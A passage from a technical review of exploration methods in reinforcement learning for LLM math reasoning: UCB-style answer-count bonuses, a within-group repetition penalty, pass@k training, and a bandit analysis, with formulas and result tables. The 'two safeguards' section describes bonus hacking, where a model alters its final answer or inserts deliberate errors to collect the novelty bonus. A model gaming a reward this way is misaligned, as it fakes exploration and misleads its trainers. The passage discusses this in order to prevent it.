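To measure this, Nguyen and colleagues saved four solutions per training question from the starting model and tracked their probabilities during training. Each update changed these probabilities more than earlier updates had, and the average effect on correct solutions became increasingly negative. A lower probability does not prove a loss of ability, because a model that only rewords its solutions would show the same drop. But when they compared pairs of checkpoints on test problems, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions went with larger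 drops in pass@128.

The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary prose. On the training questions, prose was more accurate at the start, and training gradually moved the models to prose everywhere, including on the Minerva benchmark, where code had been more accurate. The 1.5B model's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

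Clipping did not prevent the spread. The share of probability changes that exceeded the 20% limit stayed stable within the training batch but kept growing on the saved solutions. This is expected because clipping acts only on the texts in the batch.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested the effect by changing the mix of questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it almost never solved, either alone or together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up progress on the hard ones at first, but progress then levelled off lower than when the model trained on the hard ones alone. When the added problems were ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it ended up solving even fewer of the hard ones. Song and colleagues saw the same early lead and later deficit, but the cause is clearer in *POPE* because the researchers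 controlled which easy problems were present.

Chen and colleagues, whose work on overtraining came up earlier, used a training method that weights failures more heavily than successes, and skipped updates on any question the model solved in at least six of eight attempts. Pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.2%, compared with 73.7% when they updated on every question, and pass@1 was only 0.6 points lower.

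Models also lose variety on questions outside the training set. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used tasks with several correct solutions and counted how many different ones a model found in eight attempts beyond the first success. After eight passes of training, this number had fallen by 98–99% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 42–72% for larger models. In two of the five kinds of task, models trained only on the lowest difficulty level also lost variety on higher levels.

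### The bonus and its three forms

A bonus for new answers gives unsolved questions a training signal of their own. Counting is feasible because, as noted earlier, the starting models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. Song and colleagues treat two answers as the same if a program finds them mathematically equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 share a count. If $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ during training, the basic bonus is

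$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

The weight on solution $i$ in the update becomes $\hat A_i+c\,B_i$, where $\hat A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage, $c$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $B_i$ takes one of three forms:

- **UCB** uses the bonus as it stands: $B_i=b(x,a_i)$.
- **UCB-Mean** subtracts the average bonus of the other solutions in the group: $B_i=b(x,a_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}b(x,a_j)$.
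- **UCB-Con** subtracts a constant: $B_i=b(x,a_i)-b_0$.

The trainer adds the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards. If every solution in a group gets the same bonus, it therefore does not cancel automatically, whereas it would if the trainer added it to the rewards before normalisation. Under plain UCB, every sampled solution gets a positive bonus, no matter how often its answer has already appeared. The two versions with a baseline can also give negative bonuses.

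The table shows the UCB-Con calculation for four counts. Song and colleagues set $b_0$ to 0.5 on the DAPO questions and 1 on MATH, and used $c=0.1$ for Llama and $c=0.2$ for Qwen.

| Times seen, $N$ | Basic bonus | UCB-Con, $b_0=0.5$ | Added to the advantage at $c=0.2$ | UCB-Con, $b_0=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
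| 100 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.08 | −0.9 |

With $b_0=0.5$, an answer receives a bonus for its first three appearances and a penalty from the fifth onwards. With $b_0=1$, the value used on MATH, no answer receives a positive bonus, so the method only penalizes repeated answers.

UCB-Mean can reward an old answer that is rare in the current group. Suppose seven of the eight solutions in a group give an answer that the model has produced 400 times, which has a bonus of 0.05, and the eighth gives an answer that the model has produced 100 times, which has a bonus of 0.1. UCB-Mean gives the eighth solution $0.1-0.05=+0.05$, while UCB-Con with $b_0=0.5$ gives it −0.4. Song and colleagues introduced the constant baseline to avoid rewarding such answers.

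These amounts are small compared with the reward for being correct. In a group of eight with one correct solution, GRPO gives each wrong solution an advantage of −0.38, the smallest penalty possible in a mixed group of that size. UCB-Con raises this to −0.28 at most for a new wrong answer, so the update still makes that answer less likely. The bonus matters most when all eight solutions are wrong, because then nothing else distinguishes them.

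### Two safeguards

A model could easily earn the bonus by reasoning to 100 as usual and then writing 101, 102 or 103 as its final answer. Song and colleagues call this bonus hacking. To prevent it, they mask the answer tokens, so the update directly changes the probability of the trace, $\pi(y\mid x)$, but not that of the answer given the trace, $\pi(a\mid y,x)$.

Masking removes the direct incentive to change the last few tokens, but probably leaves an incentive to make pointless errors just before them. For example, adding 1 to the total in the last line of the reasoning also produces a new answer, and the tokens in that line still get the bonus.

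Under UCB-Mean and UCB-Con, Song and colleagues set the bonus to zero for the whole group when all its solutions are correct. The GRPO advantages in such a group are all zero, so only the bonus would affect the update, and after a while the correct answer has a high count. If the model has given it 400 times, UCB-Con with $b_0=0.5$ and $c=0.2$ would give each solution a weight of $0.2\times(0.05-0.5)=-0.09$, and training would make correct solutions less likely on a question the model had mastered.

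### Why plain UCB helps in training but not reliably in tests

Plain UCB solved more training questions than GRPO with both models on both datasets, and the gain was larger on harder questions. But on test benchmarks, only Llama trained on MATH improved clearly.

Song and colleagues suspect that the reason lies in the purpose of the classical bonus. Wang and colleagues give the principle behind UCB its usual name, "optimism in the face of uncertainty". UCB treats a rarely tried action as promising until there is enough evidence against it. This makes sense for a slot machine, which pays out at random, so one bad pull proves little. But a verifier is deterministic. Once it has rejected the answer 81, it will reject 81 every time, so trying it again gives no new information about the reward.

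The plain bonus nevertheless keeps rewarding that answer. Over 100 visits, the bonuses $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt{100}$ add up to about 18.6, and 17.6 of that comes after the verifier has judged the answer on the first visit. Song and colleagues hypothesise that these repeated visits to wrong answers hurt performance on new questions, and added the baselines so that frequently visited answers would get a negative signal.

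Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because on average a constant baseline does not change the direction of the update. As they acknowledge, its expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b_0\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b_0\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$$

since the probabilities always sum to 1. If the counts are fixed before the model draws the group, the same holds for the baseline in UCB-Mean, because the other solutions are independent of the one it applies to. Giving every solution in a stale group a penalty of −0.4 therefore has no average effect. What steers the model, on average, is the difference between bonuses, and a new answer beats one seen 100 times by 0.9 under all three forms.

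The rule for all-correct groups makes this equivalence slightly inexact. Omitting the constant from those groups leaves an average gradient term of $c\,b_0\,p^{n-1}\nabla_\theta p$ that favors correct solutions, where $p$ is the probability of a correct solution. At $p=0.9$, $n=8$, $c=0.2$ and $b_0=0.5$, this term is about 2% of GRPO's own gradient.

The noise in individual updates is therefore the likelier explanation. Each group has only eight samples, so positive weights on all of them raise the probability of whatever the model happened to draw, which can lock in a few answers early. Negative weights shift probability to everything the model did not draw. Either kind of noise averages out over many groups drawn from one fixed model, but in training each update changes the model that draws the next group. Running plain UCB with the all-correct rule would remove one difference and make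 the effect of the baseline easier to judge.

### Test results

The tests combined four mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. Song and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, drew eight solutions per question in training, and tested a checkpoint every 20 updates with 32 samples per question. They used no entropy bonus. Each cell in the first table shows pass@1, then pass@32, in percent, at the best checkpoint.

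| Model and training set | GRPO | UCB | UCB-Mean | UCB-Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 23.1 / 46.5 | 23.6 / 47.2 | 23.9 / 46.2 | 24.2 / 47.3 |
| Llama, DAPO | 21.8 / 47.4 | 21.4 / 47.3 | 22.3 / 47.3 | 24.3 / 44.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.5 / 63.4 | 37.9 / 63.5 | 38.7 / 61.8 | 39.5 / 63.6 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 40.3 / 62.7 | 39.7 / 62.7 | 40.7 / 63.3 | 41.9 / 64.2 |

At the end of training, the same runs scored as follows.

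| Model and training set | GRPO | UCB | UCB-Mean | UCB-Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 23.3 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 41.4 | 22.8 / 41.7 |
| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 22.1 / 37.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 38.7 / 58.6 | 39.1 / 57.8 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 39.2 / 58.0 | 40.7 / 60.3 | 41.9 / 58.9 |

UCB-Con has a higher pass@1 than GRPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. For Qwen trained on DAPO, the gain at the best checkpoint is 1.6 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.1 or 0.2.

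Pass@32 is less consistent, even though it should benefit most from variety. At its best checkpoint, Llama trained on DAPO scored 44.8% with UCB-Con and 47.4% with GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.4 points. Qwen trained on MATH finished at 57.8% with UCB-Con and 59.3% with GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6 points. Both losses are larger than the usual variation between seeds, but some of the gains are not. For example, Llama trained on DAPO finished 3.1 points ahead with UCB-Con, while GRPO's result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

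Stopping training earlier could also avoid much of the decline that the bonus limits. In all four settings, GRPO's best checkpoint had a higher pass@32 than any of the three UCB forms had at the end of training. For Llama trained on DAPO, GRPO's pass@32 fell from 47.4% to 36.2%, while UCB-Con's fell from 44.8% to 39.3%. The bonus roughly halved the decline, but the earlier GRPO model would still have been the better choice for someone who mainly wanted a high pass@32. For pass@1 in the same setting, the bonus did better than early stopping could, since UCB-Con finished at 24.2% and GRPO's best was 21.8%.

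### Variety over time, within a group and among correct solutions

UCB-Con improves pass@1 more reliably than pass@32, which fits the way it works. A model could earn a high bonus by giving one rare answer eight times in a row, then switching to another rare answer the next time it sees the question, so its answers would vary over training but not within a group. Song and colleagues point out that classical exploration usually aims to find one best policy, which may be deterministic.

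UCB-Con barely changed the number of distinct answers within groups. It produced an average of 2.93 per group of eight, compared with 2.88 for GRPO. On unsolved questions the averages were 4.86 and 4.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between the two seeds. Token entropy after 400 updates of Qwen on DAPO was also almost the same, at 0.100 for UCB-Con and 0.095 for GRPO. UCB-Con therefore achieved its higher pass@1 without making the model noticeably less certain of its next token, so it differs from the entropy bonus in practice as well as in its formula.

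Counting final answers does not directly protect a second correct strategy. In the earlier example, factoring and drawing a graph reach the same answer, so they share one count and get the same bonus. Factoring therefore keeps its tenfold lead. A half-learned method might benefit indirectly, because its mistakes would tend to produce unusual answers. But arithmetic slips in a familiar method also produce unusual answers, and the count does not distinguish between the two.

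### Questions the starting model never solved

Song and colleagues also built a hard training set from the questions that the starting model failed in all 512 attempts, which gave 996 questions for Llama. UCB-Con's lead over GRPO was larger on this set than on the others, both in questions solved during training and in distinct answers. But training on these questions did not meaningfully improve results on the test benchmarks, with or without a bonus, and the researchers describe the setting as somewhat synthetic.

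One possible reason is that a question counts as solved after one correct answer at any point in the run. When answers are short numbers, a model that keeps trying new ones will sometimes reach the right one through faulty reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, guessing without repeats takes about 500 attempts on average. The verifier rewards the faulty trace, and the model learns nothing that would help with another question.

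An entropy bonus did even less in experiments by Qu and colleagues. When they added one, together with a KL penalty, to training on their hard problems, the share of problems with a correct solution among eight samples stayed close to that of ordinary training, and entropy rose out of control. Their measure is stricter than that of Song and colleagues, because the model has to be able to solve the problem when tested. A question that Llama once answered by luck would count for Song and colleagues but probably not for Qu and colleagues.

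### Where answers can be counted

The method requires questions with a moderate number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question has too few, since the model will have tried both almost immediately. Nearly every attempt at a proof or a long program would count as new without a rule for deciding which ones are equivalent. Song and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They also tested only single-turn problems, in which the model writes one solution and stops, and they expect exploration to matter more in tasks with several turns.

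Counting answers across the run also requires training on the same questions repeatedly. At 256 questions per update, 700 updates amount to about 24 passes over MATH or 47 over the DAPO questions, so the count for a common answer can reach the hundreds. If each question appears only once, there are no earlier answers to count, and answers can repeat only within the current group.

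## Penalising repeated answers within one group of samples

A bonus based on answer counts over the whole training run can reward a model for filling each group of eight samples with copies of the answer it has given least often. The trained model might then give the same answer every time if sampled 32 times.

Song and colleagues therefore distinguish historical exploration from batch exploration, which means giving different answers within one group, whatever the model answered before. Conversely, a model could vary its answers perfectly within each group but never try any others, by giving the same eight different wrong answers each time it saw a question.

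### The Batch penalty

Their method for batch exploration, called Batch, replaces the historical bonus with a penalty for agreeing with other solutions in the group:

$$B_i=-\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb 1\{a_i=a_j\}$$

The indicator is 1 when solutions $i$ and $j$ have the same answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in a group of eight solutions, five have answer A, two have B and one has C. Each solution with answer A matches four others and gets $-4/8=-0.5$, each with B matches one other and gets $-1/8=-0.125$, and the one with C gets 0.

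The trainer multiplies these values by $c$ and adds them to the GRPO advantages. With $c=0.2$, the value used for the Qwen model, the additions are −0.1, −0.025 and 0. If all eight answers are wrong, the GRPO advantages are zero and the update depends only on these additions. If A is correct, GRPO gives each A an advantage of +0.77 and each of the others −1.29. The penalty changes these advantages only slightly, to +0.67 for A, −1.32 for B and −1.29 for C. The update discourages both wrong answers about equally, even though C is rarer.

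The penalty has a simple average effect. If $p_a$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$, a solution with that answer expects a penalty of $-\frac{n-1}{n}p_a$. Leaving aside the masking of answer tokens, the expected update is

$$-\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_a p_a\nabla_\theta p_a=-\frac{n-1}{2n}\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a p_a^2$$

The last sum is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. It is 0.47 for a model that gives three answers with probabilities 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and 0.33 for one that gives them equally often. Batch therefore resembles an entropy bonus on the answer alone, and a model would earn nothing for varying its wording.

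Song and colleagues also tried a positive version, which gives a bonus of 1 to each answer that appears only once in the group. It did not meaningfully improve results in training or in tests. In the example, only C would get the bonus, so the update would not distinguish the dominant answer A from B. The bonus would also reinforce whichever rare answer the model drew, as plain UCB does, and on a hard question that answer is usually wrong. Either property could explain the lack of improvement, but the researchers did not test them separately.

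### Slower decline, same peak

At the end of training, Batch had a higher pass@32 than GRPO in all four settings. The table gives percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Model and training set | GRPO | UCB-Con | Batch | Batch minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 39.5 | 41.7 | 42.6 | +3.1 |
| Llama, DAPO | 36.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 | +4.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 59.3 | 57.8 | 61.0 | +1.7 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 58.0 | 58.9 | 59.4 | +1.4 |

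The clearest gain is for Qwen on MATH, where the standard deviations across seeds were 0.6 points for GRPO and 0.1 for Batch. The largest gain, for Llama on DAPO, is less certain because GRPO's results there had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Batch also beat UCB-Con in every row, although UCB-Con had the higher final pass@1 in three of the four settings.

Batch's advantage over GRPO in pass@32 disappeared at the best checkpoint, where the two were within 0.5 points of each other in all four settings and each was ahead in two. The penalty slowed the later decline but did not raise the peak. As with UCB-Con, someone who cared only about pass@32 would have done better to stop GRPO early.

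Over the training run, Batch solved fewer questions and produced fewer distinct answers than UCB-Con. This is what we would expect from the cycling example, since Batch does not reward the model for moving on from answers that the verifier has already rejected.

### Variety among wrong answers

Song and colleagues also counted the distinct answers in each group of eight samples, and they measured token entropy for Qwen on DAPO after 400 updates.

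| Measure | GRPO | UCB-Con | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers, unsolved questions | 4.81 | 4.86 | 5.39 |
| Distinct answers, solved questions | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Distinct answers, all questions | 2.88 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Token entropy, incorrect outputs | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.153 |
| Token entropy, correct outputs | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.086 |

Batch raised the number of distinct answers on unsolved questions by 0.58, several times the standard deviation between the two seeds, but changed nothing on solved questions. The size of the penalty explains much of this difference, because 0.1 or 0.2 is small compared with a GRPO advantage but is the only signal when that advantage is zero.

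The average over all questions overstates how much the model's behaviour changed. The three averages for each method imply that about 30% of questions counted as unsolved under Batch, compared with 24% under GRPO. Unsolved questions have more distinct answers under any method, so their larger share accounts for over half of the rise from 2.88 to 3.23.

Entropy follows the same pattern. Batch hardly changed it on correct outputs and raised it by more than half on incorrect ones, although the standard deviation on incorrect outputs was 0.07, larger than the increase. A plain entropy bonus would encourage uncertainty in both correct and incorrect outputs.

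The historical and batch methods might still complement each other. Song and colleagues argue that covering more answers over the training run gives each group more to draw on, and that variety within groups helps prevent early collapse. The counts give little support to the first claim, since UCB-Con's groups were almost as uniform as GRPO's.

When each question has one right answer, a higher count of distinct answers on solved questions would only mean more distinct wrong answers. Like the historical counts, the penalty depends only on the final answer, so it cannot favour a less common correct strategy. If the five solutions with answer A are correct, and four factor an equation while one draws a graph, all five get −0.5.

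### Rewarding a group for one success

Another approach drops the separate bonus and trains directly on pass@k. A set of $k$ solutions earns 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise, so a failed attempt costs nothing when another attempt succeeds. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the objective is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

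Ordinary training on the average reward follows $\nabla_\theta p$. Pass@k training multiplies this gradient by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which for $k=8$ is 7.5 at a success rate of 1%, 3.1 at 12.5% and 0.06 at 50%. With $k=256$, the weight at 12.5% is below one trillionth. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' point about overtraining, that a question solved once in eight attempts can add almost nothing more to pass@256.

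In practice, the trainer has to estimate this from one group. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, first split the samples into separate sets of $k$ and gave every member the advantage of its set. They then replaced the random split with an exact average over all possible sets. The average reward of a set, $\bar R$, is then the usual pass@k estimator, and their advantage can be written as

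$$\hat A_i=\frac{u_i-\bar R}{\sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}}$$

where $u_i$ is the share of sets containing solution $i$ that include a success. For a correct solution, $u_i$ is 1.

If two of eight samples are correct and $k=4$, 15 of the 70 possible sets contain only wrong solutions, so $\bar R=55/70\approx0.79$. A wrong solution belongs to 35 sets, 25 of which include a correct solution, so its $u_i$ is 0.71. The denominator is 0.41, which gives advantages of +0.52 for correct solutions and −0.17 for wrong ones. The next table compares these values with GRPO's.

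| Correct solutions out of eight | GRPO, correct / wrong | Pass@4 training, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 0 / 0 |

With five correct solutions, every set of four includes a success and learning stops, while GRPO keeps sharpening the model's distribution. A higher learning rate can compensate for the smaller values elsewhere, but not for the changed balance between questions. Chen and colleagues add up the absolute advantages in a group and report that the total peaks at 25% accuracy under pass@k training, compared with 50% under ordinary training. With their 32 samples, the formula gives a peak at 25% for $k=4$ and at about 12.5% for $k=8$.

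### Why this is not a reward for variety

Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that, by the gradient formula, the pass@k gradient for any single question points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient and differs only in length. If the model solves a question by factoring ten times as often as by drawing a graph, pass@k training reinforces factoring ten times as much, just as GRPO does. Pass@k training also treats all wrong answers alike. When all eight solutions are wrong, Batch discourages the most common answer, while pass@k training gives every solution zero.

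Chen and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that a good policy for pass@k will produce $k$ different solutions. This doesn't follow, because each attempt is an independent draw and the model can't coordinate them. Pass@k on one question therefore depends only on $p$, the probability that a single attempt is correct, and a model that gives the same correct solution every time scores 100%.

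Variety can still help when the model cannot predict which method a question needs. Suppose 60% of questions can be solved only by method 1 and the other 40% only by method 2. Always using method 1 gives 60% on both pass@1, where that is the best possible score, and pass@8. Choosing each method about half the time lowers pass@1 to about 50% but raises pass@8 to 99.6%, so pass@8 training favours the mixture. The benefit comes from covering both kinds of question. If both methods worked on every question, pass@8 would be the same whichever the model used.

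Some of the evidence from Chen and colleagues fits this account, though they did not count correct strategies. On maze puzzles, the variety of wrong answers stayed level during ordinary training but grew under pass@k training. On other puzzles, token entropy fell to a low value under ordinary training, but under pass@k training it stayed higher and began to rise after about 200 steps.

They also checked whether the benefit came merely from giving wrong solutions some credit. Randomly changing the reward from zero to positive for 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong solutions made both pass@1 and pass@k worse, and the larger the share, the worse the results. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005 could make the model collapse, and smaller weights did not match pass@k training.

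### Gains in pass@k and the price in pass@1

On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, Chen and colleagues raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.7% to 12.9% with ordinary training and to 17.9% with pass@k training. Pass@k rose from 10.1% to 21.3% with ordinary training and to 29.8% with pass@k training. Pass@k training followed by ordinary training brought pass@1 to 30.8% and pass@k to 40.6%. Much of that last gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32B model reached 95.8% on the same puzzles with ordinary training alone, and the two-stage method raised its overall pass@1 by only 1.6 points. The large effect at 7B may therefore reflect one skill that the smaller model had not learned.

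Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found a similar benefit from changing $k$ during training. Starting with $k=8$ and switching to $k=1$ after 1,500 steps improved pass@k for every $k$ above 1, with no loss in pass@1. Keeping $k=8$ throughout lowered pass@1 but raised pass@16. On MATH, Gemma2-9B scored 20.7% and 48.4% respectively, compared with 22.2% and 42.6% after ordinary training. The best of several entropy bonuses gave 20.9% and 44.0%.

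Their method, PKPO, estimates the same gradient with different weights. In the form they used for training, it weights each correct solution by the share of sets of $k-1$ other samples that contain no correct solution, and gives wrong solutions zero weight. With two correct solutions out of eight and $k=4$, the share is $20/35\approx0.57$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same weighting by differentiating pass@k directly. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but the weights are never negative, so the update can reinforce sampled solutions but never directly discourages any.

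Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) remove that imbalance in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. Their method, MaxPO, gives solution $i$ the advantage $u_i-v_i$, where $v_i$ is the average reward of the sets that leave $i$ out. In the example, correct solutions get $1-0.57=+0.43$ and wrong ones get $0.71-0.86=-0.14$, and the eight advantages add up to zero. The researchers prove that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, and that they differ from those of Chen and colleagues only by a positive factor within each group. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a proxy for gradient noise was 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO at the end of training.

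The benchmark results favour the centred version. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The second row is Cheng and colleagues' method, which adds entropy to the advantage.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 / 69.3 | 22.4 / 62.1 |
| Entropy in the advantage | 38.4 / 70.9 | 22.1 / 63.1 |
| PKPO | 37.2 / 70.6 | 20.1 / 63.5 |
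| MaxPO | 39.9 / 74.3 | 21.8 / 65.0 |

PKPO and MaxPO both used $K=2$, which gives a question a weight of $2(1-p)$. This mild shift towards hard questions raised pass@256 over GRPO by 5.0 points for PKPO and 2.9 for MaxPO. With $K=4$, pass@256 was higher still, but pass@1 was lower.

PKPO and MaxPO also work with graded rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. The objective is then max@K, the expected best reward among $K$ samples. Suppose one model always writes programs that pass 60% of the tests, while another writes a program that passes all of them half the time and one that passes none otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, but their max@2 scores are 0.6 and 0.75. The objective can therefore favour a spread of scores even on a single question, though it still does not distinguish two programs with the same score.

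Barakat and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@1 to the interference between questions described earlier. Pass@k training gives more weight to hard questions, and updates that help with them can hurt performance on easier ones. The two methods in the earlier example conflict in this way. Over five runs of pass@8 training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the average pass@8 and pass@1 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, went from +0.03 to −0.25. Chen and colleagues saw no such loss on most of their tasks, so the size of the loss depends on whether updates for the hard questions in the training set hurt performance on the rest.

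### Questions with no success to reward

Like GRPO, pass@k training needs at least one success in the group. Qu and colleagues tested it on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved. They found that it did not make more of these problems solvable, and that its results fell further below those of ordinary training as $k$ increased. They conclude that the objective mainly limits sharpening on problems the model can already solve.

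Walder and Karkhanis report a seemingly opposite result. On an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, Gemma2-9B solved 12% of the training tasks at least once under ordinary training and 84% with $k=8$. Pass@1 on held-out tasks rose from 2.0% to 26.7%, so lucky guesses during training cannot explain the gain.

The mix of questions may explain the difference. When the model can solve some tasks and others are harder, pass@k training can shift effort from the easier tasks to the harder ones. Qu and colleagues trained on problems that were nearly all too hard for the model. The weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ is then close to $k$ for every problem, so training shifts little effort between them, and a problem's weight drops just as the model begins to solve it.

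## A bandit model of when counting answers helps

If a model has never solved a question, a bonus for new answers is useful only if it shortens the wait for the first correct solution. Song and colleagues analyse that wait in a simplified setting called the outcome-based bandit. This setting is the row of slot machines from earlier, with a label on each arm that the player sees only after pulling that arm.

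### The setting, and what regret measures

The model has $K$ arms, which stand for traces, and $m$ outcomes, which stand for final answers, with $m$ much smaller than $K$. Each arm $a$ leads to one outcome $\phi(a)$, but the learner does not know $\phi$ in advance. In each round, the learner pulls an arm, sees the outcome and receives a random reward. The average reward $\mu$ depends only on the outcome, so two traces that reach the same answer by different methods have the same average reward.

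Regret is the reward that the learner loses, on average, by not getting the best outcome in every round. Over $T$ rounds, it is

$$R_T=T\mu^*-\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(\phi(A_t))\right]$$

where $A_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$ and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best outcome. If a correct answer always earns 1 and a wrong one 0, regret is simply the expected number of wrong attempts. A learner that fails 30 times, then finds a correct trace and repeats it forever, has a regret of 30 whether $T$ is a hundred or a million.

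Without labels, the worst-case regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, a classical result that Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) restate in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*. Regret can never exceed $T$, so with a million traces this bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds a million. Labels might allow $m$ to replace $K$, so that the learner would search 50 answers instead of a million traces.

### Why a short list of answers is not enough

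Suppose that $s$ of the $K$ traces reach the best answer, and that this answer earns $\Delta$ more on average than any other. Song and colleagues prove that for every learner there is some arrangement of the traces with

$$R_T\ge c\,\Delta\cdot\min\{T,\,K/s\}$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive constant. The proof hides the $s$ best traces at random among the $K$. Every pull costs $\Delta$ until the learner hits one of them, and the labels it sees on the way do not help. If trace 17 leads to the answer 81, the learner knows not to try trace 17 again, but it has no idea where trace 18 leads. Finding a best trace therefore takes on the order of $K/s$ pulls.

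The number of answers does not appear in this bound, so a question with two possible answers can be as hard as one with 50 if equally few traces reach the right answer.

De Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (*Bandits with many optimal arms*, 2021) had found the same dependence in bandits without labels. If a share $p$ of the arms is optimal, $1/p$ plays the role of the number of arms. They also note that the problem would be easier if the arms came already sorted into $1/p$ groups, with all the optimal arms in one group. The outcome-based bandit has such a grouping, but the learner discovers it only one pull at a time.

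The bound depends on $K$ only through the ratio $K/s$. If all answers have equally many traces, $K/s=m$ and the bound no longer depends on the number of traces. With 50 equally common answers, it takes about 225 random draws on average to see all of them. The learner can then save one trace per answer and run the UCB rule on those 50, for a regret of order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$. The difficulty therefore comes from the rarity of the right answer rather than the number of traces, but in practice the questions that call for exploration are the ones whose right answer is rare.

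### Carry-over between traces

What rescues the method is an assumption that learning about one trace carries over to others with the same answer. In the strong form, once the learner has seen an answer, it knows every trace that leads there. It can return to that answer at will and exclude all those traces from its search. Each fresh try must then reveal a new answer, so the learner has seen every answer after at most $m$ tries. The rest is an ordinary bandit with $m$ arms, and the total regret is

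$$R_T\le O\big(\sqrt{mT\log T}\big)$$

For 50 answers and 10,000 rounds, the expression in brackets is about 2,100, compared with 100,000 for $\sqrt{KT}$ with a million traces.

Most of this regret comes from noisy rewards. With a deterministic verifier, the learner could keep regret to at most $m-1$, or 49 in this example, by dropping each wrong answer after one try. The theorem therefore supports counting answers instead of traces, but it doesn't specifically support a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, which suits noisy rewards.

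De Heide and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve the best possible regret without knowing roughly what share of the arms is optimal. A verifier also removes this difficulty. As Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs*, a reward of 1 for a correct answer immediately shows that nothing better exists.

Song and colleagues consider the strong form idealised, and add a soft form in which the learner can exclude only a share $\rho$ of an answer's traces after first seeing it. If $\rho$ is the same for every wrong answer and $p=s/K$ is the share of traces that are correct, the regret is of order

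$$\frac{1-\rho}{p}+\sqrt{mT\log T}$$

The first term is the cost of finding the right answer for the first time.

### A million traces, 100 of them correct

Suppose a question has a million possible traces and 50 possible answers, and that 100 of the traces are correct, so $p=0.0001$. Without carry-over, the bound on the number of fresh tries needed to find a correct trace is $1/p=10{,}000$. With $\rho=0.99$, only 9,999 of the 999,900 wrong traces remain once every wrong answer has appeared, while all 100 correct traces remain. About one in a hundred of the remaining traces is then correct, and the bound falls to $0.01/0.0001=100$.

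The figure of 100 is slightly too low, because the learner must see a wrong answer before it can exclude any of that answer's traces. The proof by Song and colleagues reverses an inequality and in effect assumes that all the exclusions are in place from the start. At $\rho=1$, it would imply that the first try always gives a correct trace. Allowing one extra try for each wrong answer, at most 49 here, corrects the error and gives about 150 tries in total. Their regret bound still holds, because its second term is large enough to cover the extra tries.

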